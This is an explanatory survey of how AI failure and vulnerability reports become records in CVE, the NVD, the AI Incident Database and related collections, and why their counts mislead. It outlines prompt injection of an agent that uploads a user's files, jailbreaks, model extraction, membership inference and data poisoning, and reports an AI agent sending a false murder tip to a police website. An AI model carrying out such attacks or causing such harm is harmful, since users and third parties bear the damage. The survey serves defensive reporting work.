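# Aggregating Reports of AI System Failures and Vulnerabilities

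## How a report of a failure becomes a database record

AI failure reporting means gathering accounts of what has gone wrong with AI systems, or could go wrong, and turning them into database entries that others can search, compare and act on. The accounts come from users, security researchers, journalists and the companies that build the systems. They go to developers, government agencies, public databases and security coordinators (bodies that tell companies about weaknesses affecting them). Much of the procedure comes from software security, where the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme (CVE) has numbered publicly known weaknesses since 1999 so that people can be sure they are discussing the same one. CVE also helped inspire the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public collection of AI failures, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024).

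### The basic terms

A *report* is one source's account of a failure or weakness. Report 2908 in the AI Incident Database (AIID), for example, is a Mashable article about a bug in OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. A *record* is a database entry about one failure or weakness, and it may rest on several reports. The Mashable article and an earlier one both support AIID's record 516. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) calls a report "evidence" and a record, or "incident ID", "an editorial synthesis". *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 5,499 reports for 1,366 AIID incidents, about four per incident.

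*Flaw* is the broadest word for what a report describes. It covers any condition or behaviour of an AI system that allows a violation of a safety, security or other policy. Krawczyk and colleagues reproduce one example, in which a language model that rates the mood of sentences gives biased ratings to the neutral sentence "This film was filmed in [country]".

A *vulnerability* is a weakness that someone could exploit to violate a security policy. An email assistant has one if it obeys instructions that a stranger has hidden in an incoming message. A *hazard* is a condition that could lead to harm, with or without an attacker. A chatbot that misstates the dose of a children's medicine is a hazard even before any parent has relied on the answer.

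An *incident* is an event in which harm, loss or a policy violation occurred. One example occurred on 20 March 2023, when ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. Some databases also include near misses. For example, AIID's editors would accept a voice-cloning scam that a bank employee stopped just before the victim sent the money.

The terms "hazard" and "vulnerability" overlap more than these examples suggest. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes one reporting form for many recipients, defines both as "a set of conditions that may lead to an incident". The only difference its table gives is that safety engineers commonly use "hazard" and security professionals "vulnerability". The form has a more useful test, a yes-or-no question on whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw.

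### One leak, from complaint to record

In a hypothetical case, a woman asks a furniture shop's chatbot when her sofa will arrive, and the chatbot gives her a stranger's name, address and phone number. She takes a screenshot and emails the shop.

At intake the file holds only what she could see: the time, what she typed and what came back. She cannot know which supplier made the chatbot or which version the shop runs, so the shop's staff add both when they forward her email to the supplier. Real reports often lack these details. Longpre and colleagues compared twelve reporting systems and found forms with between 7 and 53 fields. Developers told them that a fix depends on knowing the model, its version, and how and where the user reached it, yet most of the forms have a proper field only for the model's name.

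The supplier's security engineers validate the report by trying to make the leak happen again. They find that when one customer closes the window in the middle of an answer, the server sometimes delivers the rest of it to the next customer. They can now add a cause and a list of affected versions. They also judge the flaw to be a vulnerability, since an outsider could collect addresses by repeatedly opening and closing chats.

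The engineers then look for earlier reports of the same problem and find a three-week-old complaint from a second shop, filed under "wrong order shown". One code change fixes both, so they link the two reports and treat them as one vulnerability. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) contain much the same test: vulnerabilities that a developer can fix independently of each other should get different numbers.

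The number comes from a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), an organisation authorised to assign CVE identifiers. This supplier is too small to be one, so it applies to MITRE, the non-profit corporation that maintains the CVE programme and acts as the CNA of last resort. MITRE's request form has fields for the type of problem, the vendor, the product, the version, a description and references. The supplier can also include a severity score. If the supplier had refused to apply, MITRE would have accepted a request from the woman, provided her claim was unique and valid.

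MITRE publishes the entry on the CVE List with a link to the supplier's public notice, because the rules require at least one public reference besides the entry. The entry usually appears within an hour in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which the US standards institute NIST runs. Much of the detail that makes an entry useful arrives after publication.

NIST calls adding that detail *enrichment*, and its *CVEs and the NVD Process* describes the steps. An analyst reads the linked material, searches the web for more and labels each reference by type. The analyst then picks a weakness type from a standard list, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), and adds a severity score if nobody has supplied one. Next, the analyst lists the affected products and versions in a machine-readable naming scheme, the Common Platform Enumeration (CPE). A second team member checks the work before it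 is published.

NIST might never analyse the sofa leak. Because of a backlog, it has not analysed every entry since April 2026. It gives priority to vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used, and to those in software that the federal government uses or that a presidential order classes as critical. NIST's *Vulnerability Status* lists the label "Not Scheduled" for entries outside these categories, and anyone may ask NIST to move one into the queue.

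The severity score runs from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a formula that combines judgements such as whether an attacker can attack over a network and how much confidential data would leak. The supplier's engineers can send a score with their application. If they do, that score will probably be the only one, because NIST (2026) has announced that it will no longer routinely add a second.

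Priority, the order in which people should deal with flaws, depends on things that neither the supplier nor NIST knows. The shop's technicians know how many visitors the chatbot has, whether it can reach payment data, and what else is waiting for repair. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, helps them by publishing the KEV catalog, a list of vulnerabilities that attackers have already exploited.

Suppose a newspaper also reports the leak of the stranger's address. An AIID editor can open a record from the article, but the editor's checks differ from the engineers'. Atherton and McGregor have editors confirm that the source describes a specific event, that the harm would probably not have happened in the same way without the AI system, and that no existing record covers it. Nobody at AIID tries to reproduce the leak. The editor writes a title and a description of about 500 characters, names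 the developer, the deployer and the people harmed, and adds "reportedly" where the evidence is an allegation. The failure now has records in two databases, and the procedure doesn't guarantee a link between them.

### Who does what in software security

In software security, several parties share this work. CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) assign the identifiers and write the first version of each entry. Many CNAs make software or hardware, and others are open-source projects, research groups, bug bounty companies (which pay outsiders for finding flaws) or national response teams. The CNA whose scope fits best, often the product's maker, has the first chance to assign an identifier. If the vulnerability is already public and that CNA declines or doesn't respond within 72 hours, a supervising body in the CVE Program decides whether a vulnerability exists and, if so, directs another CNA to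 assign the identifier. The CVE Program maintains the list of entries, and the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) adds information to them.

Scanners and patching tools, at the end of the chain, compare an organisation's installed software with the list of affected products. They depend heavily on enrichment. Anchore, a scanner maker, explains in *NVD crisis one year later* that it built its own public database of enriched entries so that its tools could detect vulnerable packages NIST had not reached. Anchore uses that gap to sell a product, but the dependence is easy to see in an actual entry.

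OpenAI published a report, *March 20 ChatGPT outage*, on the ChatGPT leak of March 2023. According to the report, the company kept user information in a fast temporary store named Redis and reached it through an open-source library, redis-py. When a server cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the reply stayed in the connection, and the next unrelated request could receive it. This usually caused an error. Sometimes, though, the leftover data was of the type the second request expected, and one user's data appeared on another user's screen. A change to OpenAI's servers on the morning of March 20 had caused a surge of cancellations.

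The table below sets the bare entry, from the CVE Program's *CVE-2023-28858* (2023), beside what analysts added ten days later, from NIST's *CVE-2023-28858*.

| Field | Bare entry, published 26 March 2023 | After NIST's analysis of 5 April 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Prose: redis-py before 4.5.3 can send response data to the client of an unrelated request | Unchanged |
| Vendor and product | "n/a" | Redis, redis-py |
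| Affected versions | "n/a" | Below 4.3.6; 4.4.0 up to but excluding 4.4.3; 4.5.0 up to but excluding 4.5.3 |
| Weakness type | "n/a" | CWE-193, off-by-one error |
| Severity | None | A CVSS code that records eight judgements |
| References | Six links without labels | Links with labels; OpenAI's post counts as a third-party advisory |

The bare entry gives the product and a version only in its prose, so a scanner that matches on the product and version fields finds "n/a" and has nothing to compare with the software on a machine. The severity row contains a string of letters that stands for the analyst's conclusions. An attacker could reach the weakness over a network, without an account or a user's help, but only under conditions that are hard to arrange, and the loss of confidentiality would be limited. INCIBE's *CVE-2023-28858* (2023), the copy published by Spain's national cybersecurity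 institute, gives this a score of 3.7, or "low".

That seems at odds with OpenAI's disclosure that the bug may have exposed payment-related information for 1.2% of the paying subscribers active in a nine-hour window. This information could include names, email and payment addresses, card expiry dates and the last four digits of card numbers, though OpenAI believed that very few people's data had actually reached anyone else. The score applies to the redis-py bug wherever anyone runs the library, while the damage at OpenAI depended on what OpenAI kept in its store. CISA added its own judgements to the CVE entry in February 2025, almost two years later, and listed exploitation as "none", which is also consistent with the leak because OpenAI described it as an accident.

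The AI Incident Database's *Incident 516* covers the same morning, based on two Mashable articles. It lists ChatGPT users as the harmed party and ChatGPT, chatbots and large language models as the systems involved, but not redis-py. A program rather than an editor assigned its risk categories. One of them gives "AI" as the main cause, which is doubtful because the fault was in ordinary caching software.

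### The AI databases

Five collections come up repeatedly in work on AI failures:

- AIID, which the Responsible AI Collaborative maintains, holds incident records that human editors build from submitted reports.
- The OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (OECD AIM), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, groups news articles automatically into incidents and hazards.
- AIAAIC is a public repository, curated by hand, of incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation.
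- The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) is a public catalogue of AI vulnerabilities and the reports that support them, and a small one: Krawczyk and colleagues counted 40 vulnerabilities and 10 reports on its site.
- MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of the techniques that attackers use against AI systems, on the pattern of an older MITRE catalogue for conventional computer networks.

### Why anyone combines them

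No single source covers every failure, and two sources that report the same one often describe it differently. In January 2024, a ChatGPT user found strangers' conversations, some containing passwords, in his chat history. In the article kept by the AI Incident Database, he insisted that they had simply appeared there. OpenAI said somebody had taken over his account. The user could only report what was on his screen, because he couldn't see the server logs. OpenAI had the logs, but it also had an interest in how the incident was explained.

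*ChatGPT Data Leak Exposes User Conversations and Credentials* (OECD, 2024) gathers more than thirty news articles in English and Spanish, and the OECD's software labels each one separately. Two of them, from Android Headlines and Wonderful Engineering, trace the leak to a compromised account. The software classed the first as an incident and the second as "complementary information". Someone who had only one of these articles would get a different idea of whether an AI failure had occurred, depending on which one it was.

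Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI companies publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness. If a researcher reports a weakness to only one company, that company may fix it while other companies' models remain vulnerable.

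## What counts as a vulnerability in an AI system

Anyone who receives a report of an AI weakness has to decide whether it is a vulnerability. That decision affects whether the weakness gets a CVE identifier, whether scanners can look for it and, at many companies, whether the person who found it earns a reward. The decision is usually easy for a bug in ordinary code, but it is harder when a model does something its developer didn't want, because there may be no faulty line of code.

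### The CVE Program's definition

The CVE Program defines a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit, causing harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability. An attacker can read something private, alter something or stop a system from working. The definition also covers, more broadly, any conditions or behaviours that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". An implicit policy can be an unwritten assumption, such as when someone connects an email assistant to her inbox and assumes that strangers can't use it to read her mail.

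Under the programme's rules, CNAs shouldn't treat a behaviour as a vulnerability unless it has a security impact, such as giving an attacker more access. They should normally agree with a supplier that says its own product has a vulnerability. If a CNA can't decide after a reasonable effort, it should assign an identifier anyway so that people can discuss the problem.

A product qualifies if it is, or once was, publicly available. A model that a bank built for its own staff shouldn't get an entry, but a chatbot that runs only on its maker's servers can have one, tagged as a hosted service. CNAs must not grant or refuse an entry solely because a product uses AI. In the We Speak CVE podcast episode *Expected Impact of the CNA Rules 4.0*, CVE Board members also described assignment as technology neutral.

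### Four cases

The following cases are hypothetical, and the answers come from applying the rules to them.

A company runs server software that loads AI models and uses them to answer requests. Some model files can contain program code as well as numbers, and this software runs any code it finds. An attacker uploads such a file and takes over the machine. The flaw in the server software should get an identifier because it let the attacker gain access. The developer can fix it by preventing the software from running the code or by switching to a file format that can't contain any. If other products include the same loading code, they share the identifier.

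In the next case, a programmer uses an AI agent, a system that can take actions such as opening files and sending messages. The agent reads a web page containing hidden instructions to upload the programmer's private files, and it follows them. This kind of attack is called *prompt injection*. This case should also get an identifier, since a stranger has obtained private files. The affected product would be the agent application, whose developer could require the user's approval before each upload or block unknown addresses. These changes would make the leak harder to cause, even though they wouldn't make the model better at distinguishing instructions from other text.

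The number of identifiers is less clear when several agents rely on the same model. Under the rules, each vulnerable agent gets its own identifier if the model can be used securely; otherwise they all share one. CNAs that are unsure should assign separate identifiers.

A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. Suppose the same role-playing prompt gets bomb-making instructions from three companies' chatbots. This probably doesn't qualify as a vulnerability, because the user has obtained dangerous text but no new access to anyone's data or computer. CNAs also shouldn't count ways around "inherently imperfect" detection or mitigation techniques, and training a model to refuse looks like one of those techniques.

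The jailbreak could also reasonably be considered a vulnerability. The rule on imperfect techniques, which the CVE Program clarified in August 2026, has an exception for any technique that is "fundamentally ineffective", and a prompt that defeats three companies' training could be evidence that such training is ineffective in this sense. A company could also declare the jailbreak a vulnerability in its own model, and other CNAs should then agree. Each company's model would probably get its own identifier unless the companies had built on the same model. The companies could retrain their models or filter prompts and answers, but a reworded prompt might get past either fix.

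In the last case, a hiring model gives women lower scores than men with similar experience. This bias gets no identifier, because nobody has attacked anything or broken a security policy. If the employer built the model for its own use, the rule on public availability would exclude it as well. Fixing the bias might mean retraining or withdrawing the model, and the employer might also need to reconsider people it has already rejected. If applicants could raise their scores by hiding text in their CVs, that would be a vulnerability, but fixing it wouldn't remove the bias.

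### Whether models should have identifiers

Two early cases show how unevenly CVE identifiers have been assigned to weaknesses in AI systems. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) reports that a weakness in a system from the security company Proofpoint received the identifier CVE-2019-20634. Attackers could use the system's scores to build a copy of its model, and the remedy was to reveal less information. A weakness that researchers at Skylight Cyber found in Cylance's AI malware detector received a public notice from CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates vulnerability reports, but no CVE identifier.

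*On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2021), a later paper by people from the same centre, examines what would happen if machine-learning flaws routinely received CVE identifiers. It considers this separately for the learning algorithm, which is the procedure for training a model, and for the trained model, at six stages of handling a vulnerability, from discovery to response. It also notes that CVE identifiers apply to vulnerabilities in products and protocols, while categories of weakness belong in the separate CWE list.

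That distinction supports the best objection to numbering flaws in algorithms. Such a flaw could affect every model trained with the algorithm, so the entry would be more like a category and wouldn't help anyone decide which product to repair. One reply is that the CVE Program numbers flaws in communication protocols, even though one such flaw can also affect thousands of products. The comparison holds only if someone can correct the algorithm and developers can adopt the corrected version.

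NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues against assigning CVE numbers to trained models. It describes a model as a file of numbers that other software loads and uses, and compares it to a database behind a badly written website. If an attacker can type database commands into the site's search box and extract private data, the database has worked as designed and the website needs the fix. By the same reasoning, if someone copies a model by sending it unlimited queries, the service should have restricted access. If an altered stop sign fools a vision model, the application should have detected the altered input or limited its effects.

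For any suggested model CVE, NVIDIA proposes asking whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that breaks a security property, and whether an identifier would help users of that particular model rather than only repeat that a known attack works on all models. NVIDIA's answer to both is nearly always no. It makes a possible exception for deliberate poisoning, in which an attacker plants training examples so that, say, a hidden mark makes an image classifier give the wrong label. With an identifier, users could check whether they have the affected file. The CVE rules also allow, but don't require, identifiers for products that someone has modified to be malicious.

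NVIDIA's summary of the CVE definition leaves out the broader wording about security policies, which makes models look easier to exclude than they are. The more serious objection is that some fixes belong in the model. NVIDIA recommends differential privacy to protect against leaks of training data and treats it as a measure for the surrounding system. But *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (Fazelnia, Moshtari and Mirakhorli, 2024) describes it as noise that developers add to the data or the model's parameters during training. An application developer can't do this to a model that someone else has already trained.

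NVIDIA could reply that all models can memorise training data, so an identifier would add nothing. That is a good reason not to assign one to the general tendency, but a weaker reason when one version of a downloadable model recites a patient's medical record and the next version doesn't. In that case, users of the old version could learn from an identifier that they should upgrade.

### Proposals for a separate process

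None of this helps with the hiring model, which has no security flaw to assign a number to. For such problems, Cattell and colleagues propose a process called Coordinated Flaw Disclosure. The vendor first publishes a model card, a document describing the system's purpose and known limits. Unexpected behaviour counts as a flaw if it falls outside the card's stated intent and scope. This definition is narrower than the general meaning of "flaw" because it depends on what the vendor wrote. In one of their sample cards, the vendor of a malware detector promises a false-positive rate of 0.001 and a false-negative rate of 0.1 for larger customers.

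Someone who finds a flaw submits examples of inputs and outputs that contradict the card. The vendor checks that the examples support the claim, then decides whether the behaviour is within scope and goes against the stated intent. If the vendor rejects the report, the person can appeal to an independent panel, which may look at confidential data. Once the vendor or the panel accepts a report, the reporting system saves the examples and reruns them on later versions of the AI system, in case the problem comes back.

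The panel exists because a few bad outputs prove little. Someone could pick fifty low-scoring women out of ten thousand applicants and present them as evidence of bias. An employer could dismiss a sound report by claiming that its full data shows no difference. Even with the full data, the panel would need to decide how large a gap counts. Cattell and colleagues point out that if a card promises an unbiased hiring model and allows no margin for error, any gap is strictly a violation. The panel might still not recognise a gap within industry standards as a violation.

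One objection is that vendors write the standard for judging their own products. A vague card would leave very little to report, and Cattell and colleagues call the card for one Mistral model too sparse for their process. They address this with a "common use" clause, which brings a use into scope once enough people have adopted it, even if the vendor never planned for it. They don't say how many people are enough, and they leave it to vendors to put the process in place.

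Fazelnia and colleagues want a dedicated AI vulnerability database with its own identifiers, which they call AIVD (a different project from the existing AVID). They argue that existing databases suit fixed code and have no way to record problems that arise from training data or from a model's behaviour. Each AIVD record would have fifteen fields, including the model's details, the root cause and ways to reduce the risk. The database would include bias, so it could have a record for the hiring model.

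The worked example is an attack that reveals whether a particular person's data was in a model's training set. The attacker trains imitation models on similar data, then compares how they respond to examples they have and haven't seen. The attacker then looks for the same pattern in the target model's answers. The record suggests three defences: returning only the most likely answers, rounding the probabilities and using differential privacy.

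Those details would help someone fix the problem. The record is less clear about what is vulnerable. It names Google's and Amazon's cloud platforms, but the attack could work on other services that return detailed probabilities. It also gives a severity of 9.0 out of 10, although the paper describes severity scoring for AI as an open research problem.

A second database would also create more work for security staff, who would have to match records when a file-leaking agent received both a CVE identifier and an AI-CVE identifier. An AI database could instead add information to existing CVE entries without issuing new numbers, as the NVD has long done. Fazelnia and colleagues could object that the CVE list doesn't hold the details they need, but that is a stronger argument for adding fields than for creating new identifiers.

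*Mind the Gap* (Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues, 2024) argues that adapting the established processes is "doomed to fail". Many attacks work on almost any model, so another entry for a vulnerable model adds little. Defences are often unreliable, and investigators may be unable to tell whether a problem came from the data, reused model weights or code. Companies may also refuse to share the models that others would need to reproduce the problem. How dangerous an error is also depends on the setting. Confusing red with green is dangerous in a self-driving car, but not in a supermarket checkout that identifies apples.

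Reports would record which weaknesses attackers actually use. Companies could share harmful inputs in batches so that others could test and strengthen their own systems. A company that wanted to keep its model secret could demonstrate the same weakness on a public model.

The difference from ordinary software may be smaller than Bieringer and colleagues suggest. CNAs can already assign identifiers to vulnerabilities that have no fix, and one entry can cover many products that share vulnerable code. Bieringer and colleagues also accept that conventional security incidents are currently more common. Their best reply is that researchers usually give a company time to repair a flaw before publishing it, but some AI attacks may never have a full fix. This is convincing for jailbreaks, but less so for the agent that leaks files, because its developer can release an ordinary update.

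### What CNAs and companies accept in practice

In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) used a set of AI agents to sort about 128,000 CVE entries from 2021 to 2025 into three groups: unrelated to AI, AI supply chain and adversarial AI. Some agents proposed labels and others criticised them. The supply-chain group contains traditional vulnerabilities in the software around AI, and the adversarial group contains attacks on AI itself.

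About 1.57% of the entries, or roughly 2,000, concerned AI. Supply-chain vulnerabilities made up 1.05% of all entries (about 1,340) and adversarial ones 0.52% (about 670). Two thirds of the AI-related entries were therefore the ordinary kind of bug that NVIDIA thinks CVEs are for. CNAs have also given identifiers to adversarial problems, mostly since 2024, but the totals don't show whether these entries are for models or the applications around them.

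The smaller figure is sensitive to sorting mistakes. If the agents had wrongly labelled 0.5% of the unrelated entries as adversarial, they would have produced about 630 false cases, nearly as many as the whole adversarial group. Maugeri also found that some types of attack in NIST's taxonomy rarely appeared, and called for more detailed CVE entries and for classifiers that also read the linked advisories.

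Many reports go straight to a company, which applies its own rules. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors, chosen from product lists by the research firm Gartner. It found 168 policies or contact pages, while 96 vendors had no public way to report a vulnerability. Only 48 vendors mentioned AI issues. The researchers split the relevant passages from those policies into 422 pieces of text. Two researchers independently coded a sample of 100 pieces, with high agreement (Cohen's kappa of 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance).

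The table below gives the number of times these policies accepted or excluded some common types of problem.

| Type of problem | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Copying a model (model extraction) | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
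| Hallucination (false output) | 1 | 6 |

Vendors mostly accepted problems they described by their effect on security, such as access to another customer's data. They were more likely to exclude a jailbreak or a false answer. A report about the file-leaking agent might therefore have a better chance of being accepted if it leads with the stolen files and then mentions prompt injection.

Eight vendors excluded problems without a demonstrable impact, and seven excluded behaviour they expected from a model. Others cited poor reproducibility, low risk or the lack of a direct fix. Google says it excludes jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and may be infeasible to prevent completely. Anthropic, by contrast, invites reports about the safety of its models.

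Companies sometimes accept reports of AI issues that their policies exclude. Eight vendors, including OpenAI and GitHub, directed these issues to another channel, such as a form or a safety email address, but offered no reward there. A company may also fix AI flaws even if its policy doesn't mention AI. The coding company Cursor, for example, fixed a flaw that let an attacker run code on a user's machine through prompt injection.

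Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database that involved vendors in their sample. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation accounted for 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports about such problems. The gap is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because the database relies heavily on news coverage, and journalists are more likely to hear about an offensive chatbot answer than about a security flaw that a company quietly fixed.

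## Where reports come from and which failures go unrecorded

By late September 2026, the AI Incident Database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page had reached Incident 1697. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) showed about 17,629 incidents and hazards in mid-September. Both collections are worldwide in scope, so the gap comes from how they find and count their material. Neither total includes failures that nobody made public.

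### How the databases get their records

AIID depends on people who send it links. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 5,866 submissions, of which 4,932 (84%) came from 123 named contributors. Most contributors send in articles they happen to read, though some set up keyword alerts or run searches. The material is mainly news, with some academic papers, legal filings and social media posts. Besides incidents, the editors who check submissions accept "issues", which *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* describes as harms that have not yet occurred or been detected.

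AIM uses software to select incidents and hazards from the news. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that the news platform Event Registry processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into "events". AIM takes the events with AI-related tags, about 1,000 a day. A small language model discards those that seem irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated. The models then label each article separately, and the event takes the most common label. For example, an event first labelled an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles are labelled hazards. The OECD says in one place that this process yields around 10 events a day, and in another that it yields 30. It doesn't independently verify what the articles say.

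AIM is larger partly because it includes hazards. When Mengesha and colleagues compared the two, AIID had 1,460 incidents, while AIM had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. AIM also has more general articles about a trend and more duplicates, since an article that appears more than four days after an event can become a new entry. Its total varies from day to day, and the OECD also showed about 17,048 in mid-September.

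AIAAIC's curators also work from public reports. Their form has a field for transparency problems, which could cover a complaint that a city won't explain how its algorithm works. Turri and Dzombak put the repository at over 850 entries in their 2022 conference poster, *Why We Need to Know More*.

AVID and MITRE ATLAS collect technical material. Contributors submit vulnerabilities to AVID, which concentrates on weaknesses from the development phase. All the vulnerabilities that Krawczyk and colleagues found there date from 2022 and 2023, and only two of the reports are from 2025. Alongside ATLAS, its catalogue of attack techniques, MITRE runs an incident-sharing scheme. Organisations submit accounts of what happened to their AI systems, and MITRE shares them in anonymised form. Krawczyk and colleagues cite a study that drew 89 real-world attack scenarios from ATLAS and AIID combined.

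The MIT AI Incident Tracker classifies 1,600 incidents from AIID, according to MIT's *How is AI harming us?*. It does not collect incidents itself. A language-model pipeline built by the company Arcola AI uses AIID's reports to label each incident by cause, type of risk and severity of harm. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) presented the tool as a proof of concept.

If AIID and the tracker both show a surge in deepfake fraud, that is one piece of evidence, not two, because any failure missing from AIID is also missing from the tracker. The tracker can also add mistakes. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot comparison with human experts that covered ten incidents. An older version of MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* classed 35% of incidents as "high risk" under the EU AI Act, and a newer version classes 26% that way. AIID may have grown between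 the versions, so relabelling may explain only part of the change.

### From a failure to a record

A failure can go unrecorded at several points. Someone must notice it, recognise that AI was involved and tell somebody else. A newspaper, court or company must then make it public, and an editor or software must find it. Mengesha and colleagues describe a similar path in six stages and add the final condition that the report must fit the database's definition.

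A harm is hard to notice when it shows up only by comparing people. A woman who doesn't get an interview can't see that a hiring model gave a similar man a higher score.

Whether an error is attributed to AI can depend on luck. In AIID's Incident 1695, an AI transcription tool reportedly added a false claim about psychedelic mushrooms to an Australian patient's medical record. She knew AI was transcribing the appointment because the clinic had asked for her consent, but a patient who didn't know this might have blamed the doctor.

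Someone also has to report the failure. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that the tip ended up as spam and never reached the police. The public learned of the incident in October because Anthropic disclosed it.

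Some failures are more likely to be published than others. Mengesha and colleagues expect databases to record sudden, dramatic harm to English-speaking victims who have the means to make themselves heard. They describe a failure that would probably go unrecorded, in which a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country penalises people in certain postcodes. No single applicant can afford to pursue it, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the system.

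An incident database may miss even published stories. AIID has a cluster of incidents from Kosovo because Atherton, one of its editors, noticed reports of fake AI videos around the country's election and worked backwards through the local press for earlier cases (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). Without that search, AIID would have had few records of the incidents in those articles.

The losses multiply. The following table uses invented numbers for two kinds of harm, one twenty times as common as the other.

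| Stage | Deepfake investment scams | Women underrated by hiring models |
|---|---|---|
| Cases that occur | 10,000 | 200,000 |
| Someone notices | 5,000 (50%) | 20,000 (10%) |
| Someone attributes it to AI | 4,000 (80%) | 10,000 (50%) |
| Someone reports it | 2,000 (50%) | 2,000 (20%) |
| A newspaper or court publishes it | 400 (20%) | 400 (20%) |
| An editor finds it | 200 (50%) | 200 (50%) |

Half of the database's records describe deliberate harm, although scams make up less than 5% of the cases that occurred.

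MIT reports that about half of all AIID incidents are tagged "intentional", and that fraud, scams and targeted manipulation make up the vast majority of incidents involving malicious actors. Its charts show the intentional share rising every year from 2021 to 2025. Deliberate misuse may well have grown, since convincing fakes have become easier to make. But scams may also be reported more often than biased scores, because they leave victims with a bank statement and a story that a newspaper can print, which biased scores usually don't. The true intentional share could therefore be much lower than half, or higher if many people are too embarrassed to admit that they fell for a fake.

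Only about 2% of the incidents are tagged "pre-deployment". Developers' staff see most failures that happen before release, and they often have no reason to publish them. A model in testing also seldom harms anyone outside the company, so many of its failures wouldn't meet AIID's definition of an incident. We therefore can't tell from the 2% figure whether testing goes well.

A recent press report suggests that many incidents stay inside companies. Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, relays an Axios story about tens of thousands of incidents involving AI agents at OpenAI and other developers, most with no known real-world harm. Atherton groups eleven of AIID's new incidents for May to July 2026 under agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse. The two counts aren't directly comparable, because the companies presumably count much smaller events than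 AIID would.

### Why a rising count isn't a rising rate

Booth (2026) reported in *TIME* that AI incidents rose 50% year over year from 2022 to 2024, according to AIID, and that the first ten months of 2025 had passed the total for 2024. To tell whether AI systems are becoming more dangerous, one would also need a denominator, such as the number of conversations, journeys or decisions in which a system could have caused the harm.

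The number of records is roughly the product of three quantities:

records = uses × harm per use × chance that a harm gets recorded

Suppose people have a million conversations with a chatbot in one year, one in a thousand does harm, and one harm in a hundred is recorded in a database. The database gains ten records that year. The next year there are four million conversations and only one in two thousand does harm, but journalists have become interested, so one harm in fifty is recorded. The database gains forty records, four times as many as the year before, even though each conversation was half as likely to do harm.

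AIID's batches show how much the last factor can vary. Atherton's roundup for August to October 2025 covers 101 incident numbers. The next two batches had 108 and 109, and the one for May to July 2026 had 148. At least fifteen of those 148 incidents concern Kosovo, equal to more than a third of the increase. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs, since they partly reflect what the editors were researching. A batch can also include incidents from well before the period it covers. Incident 1476, in the same batch, is a wrongful arrest in Maryland from June 2021.

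The OECD uses total AI news as a rough denominator. It says that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of that news. This share would also fall if newspapers published more about AI companies' profits, even if harm stayed the same. AIM is better suited to studying press coverage than to measuring harm. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* uses it this way, sorting the coverage into 14 themes and tracking which ones gain or lose attention relative to the others.

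Aviation has much longer experience with this problem. Pilots, mechanics and flight attendants send confidential accounts of things that went wrong to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). Turri and Dzombak put its size at over a million reports in 2022. NASA cautions users against inferring from the reports how common a problem is, because people choose whether to write. Pilots may send a hundred reports about a confusing runway sign because the sign is getting worse or because a pilots' newsletter has just mentioned it. The reports are good for learning how something went wrong. Aviation can estimate how often it happens from accident investigations and records of how many flights took place, but nobody has comparable records for most uses of AI.

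Turri and Dzombak most want AI databases to copy the confidentiality of ASRS, because it might persuade engineers to describe failures that they would never discuss with a journalist. They also see a limit to the comparison with aviation, because aircraft accidents often trace back to a faulty component that many aircraft share, while AI failures have tended to depend on the particular system and setting. That difference has shrunk now that so many products run on the same few language models.

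### Estimating how many are missing

*Capture-recapture*, a method epidemiologists use to estimate how many cases of a disease their records have missed, could in principle do the same for AI incidents. Biologists use it to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some, mark them, release them and later catch a second batch. The share of marked fish in the second batch indicates what share of the lake's fish they caught the first time. For AI incidents, one database would be the first catch and another the second.

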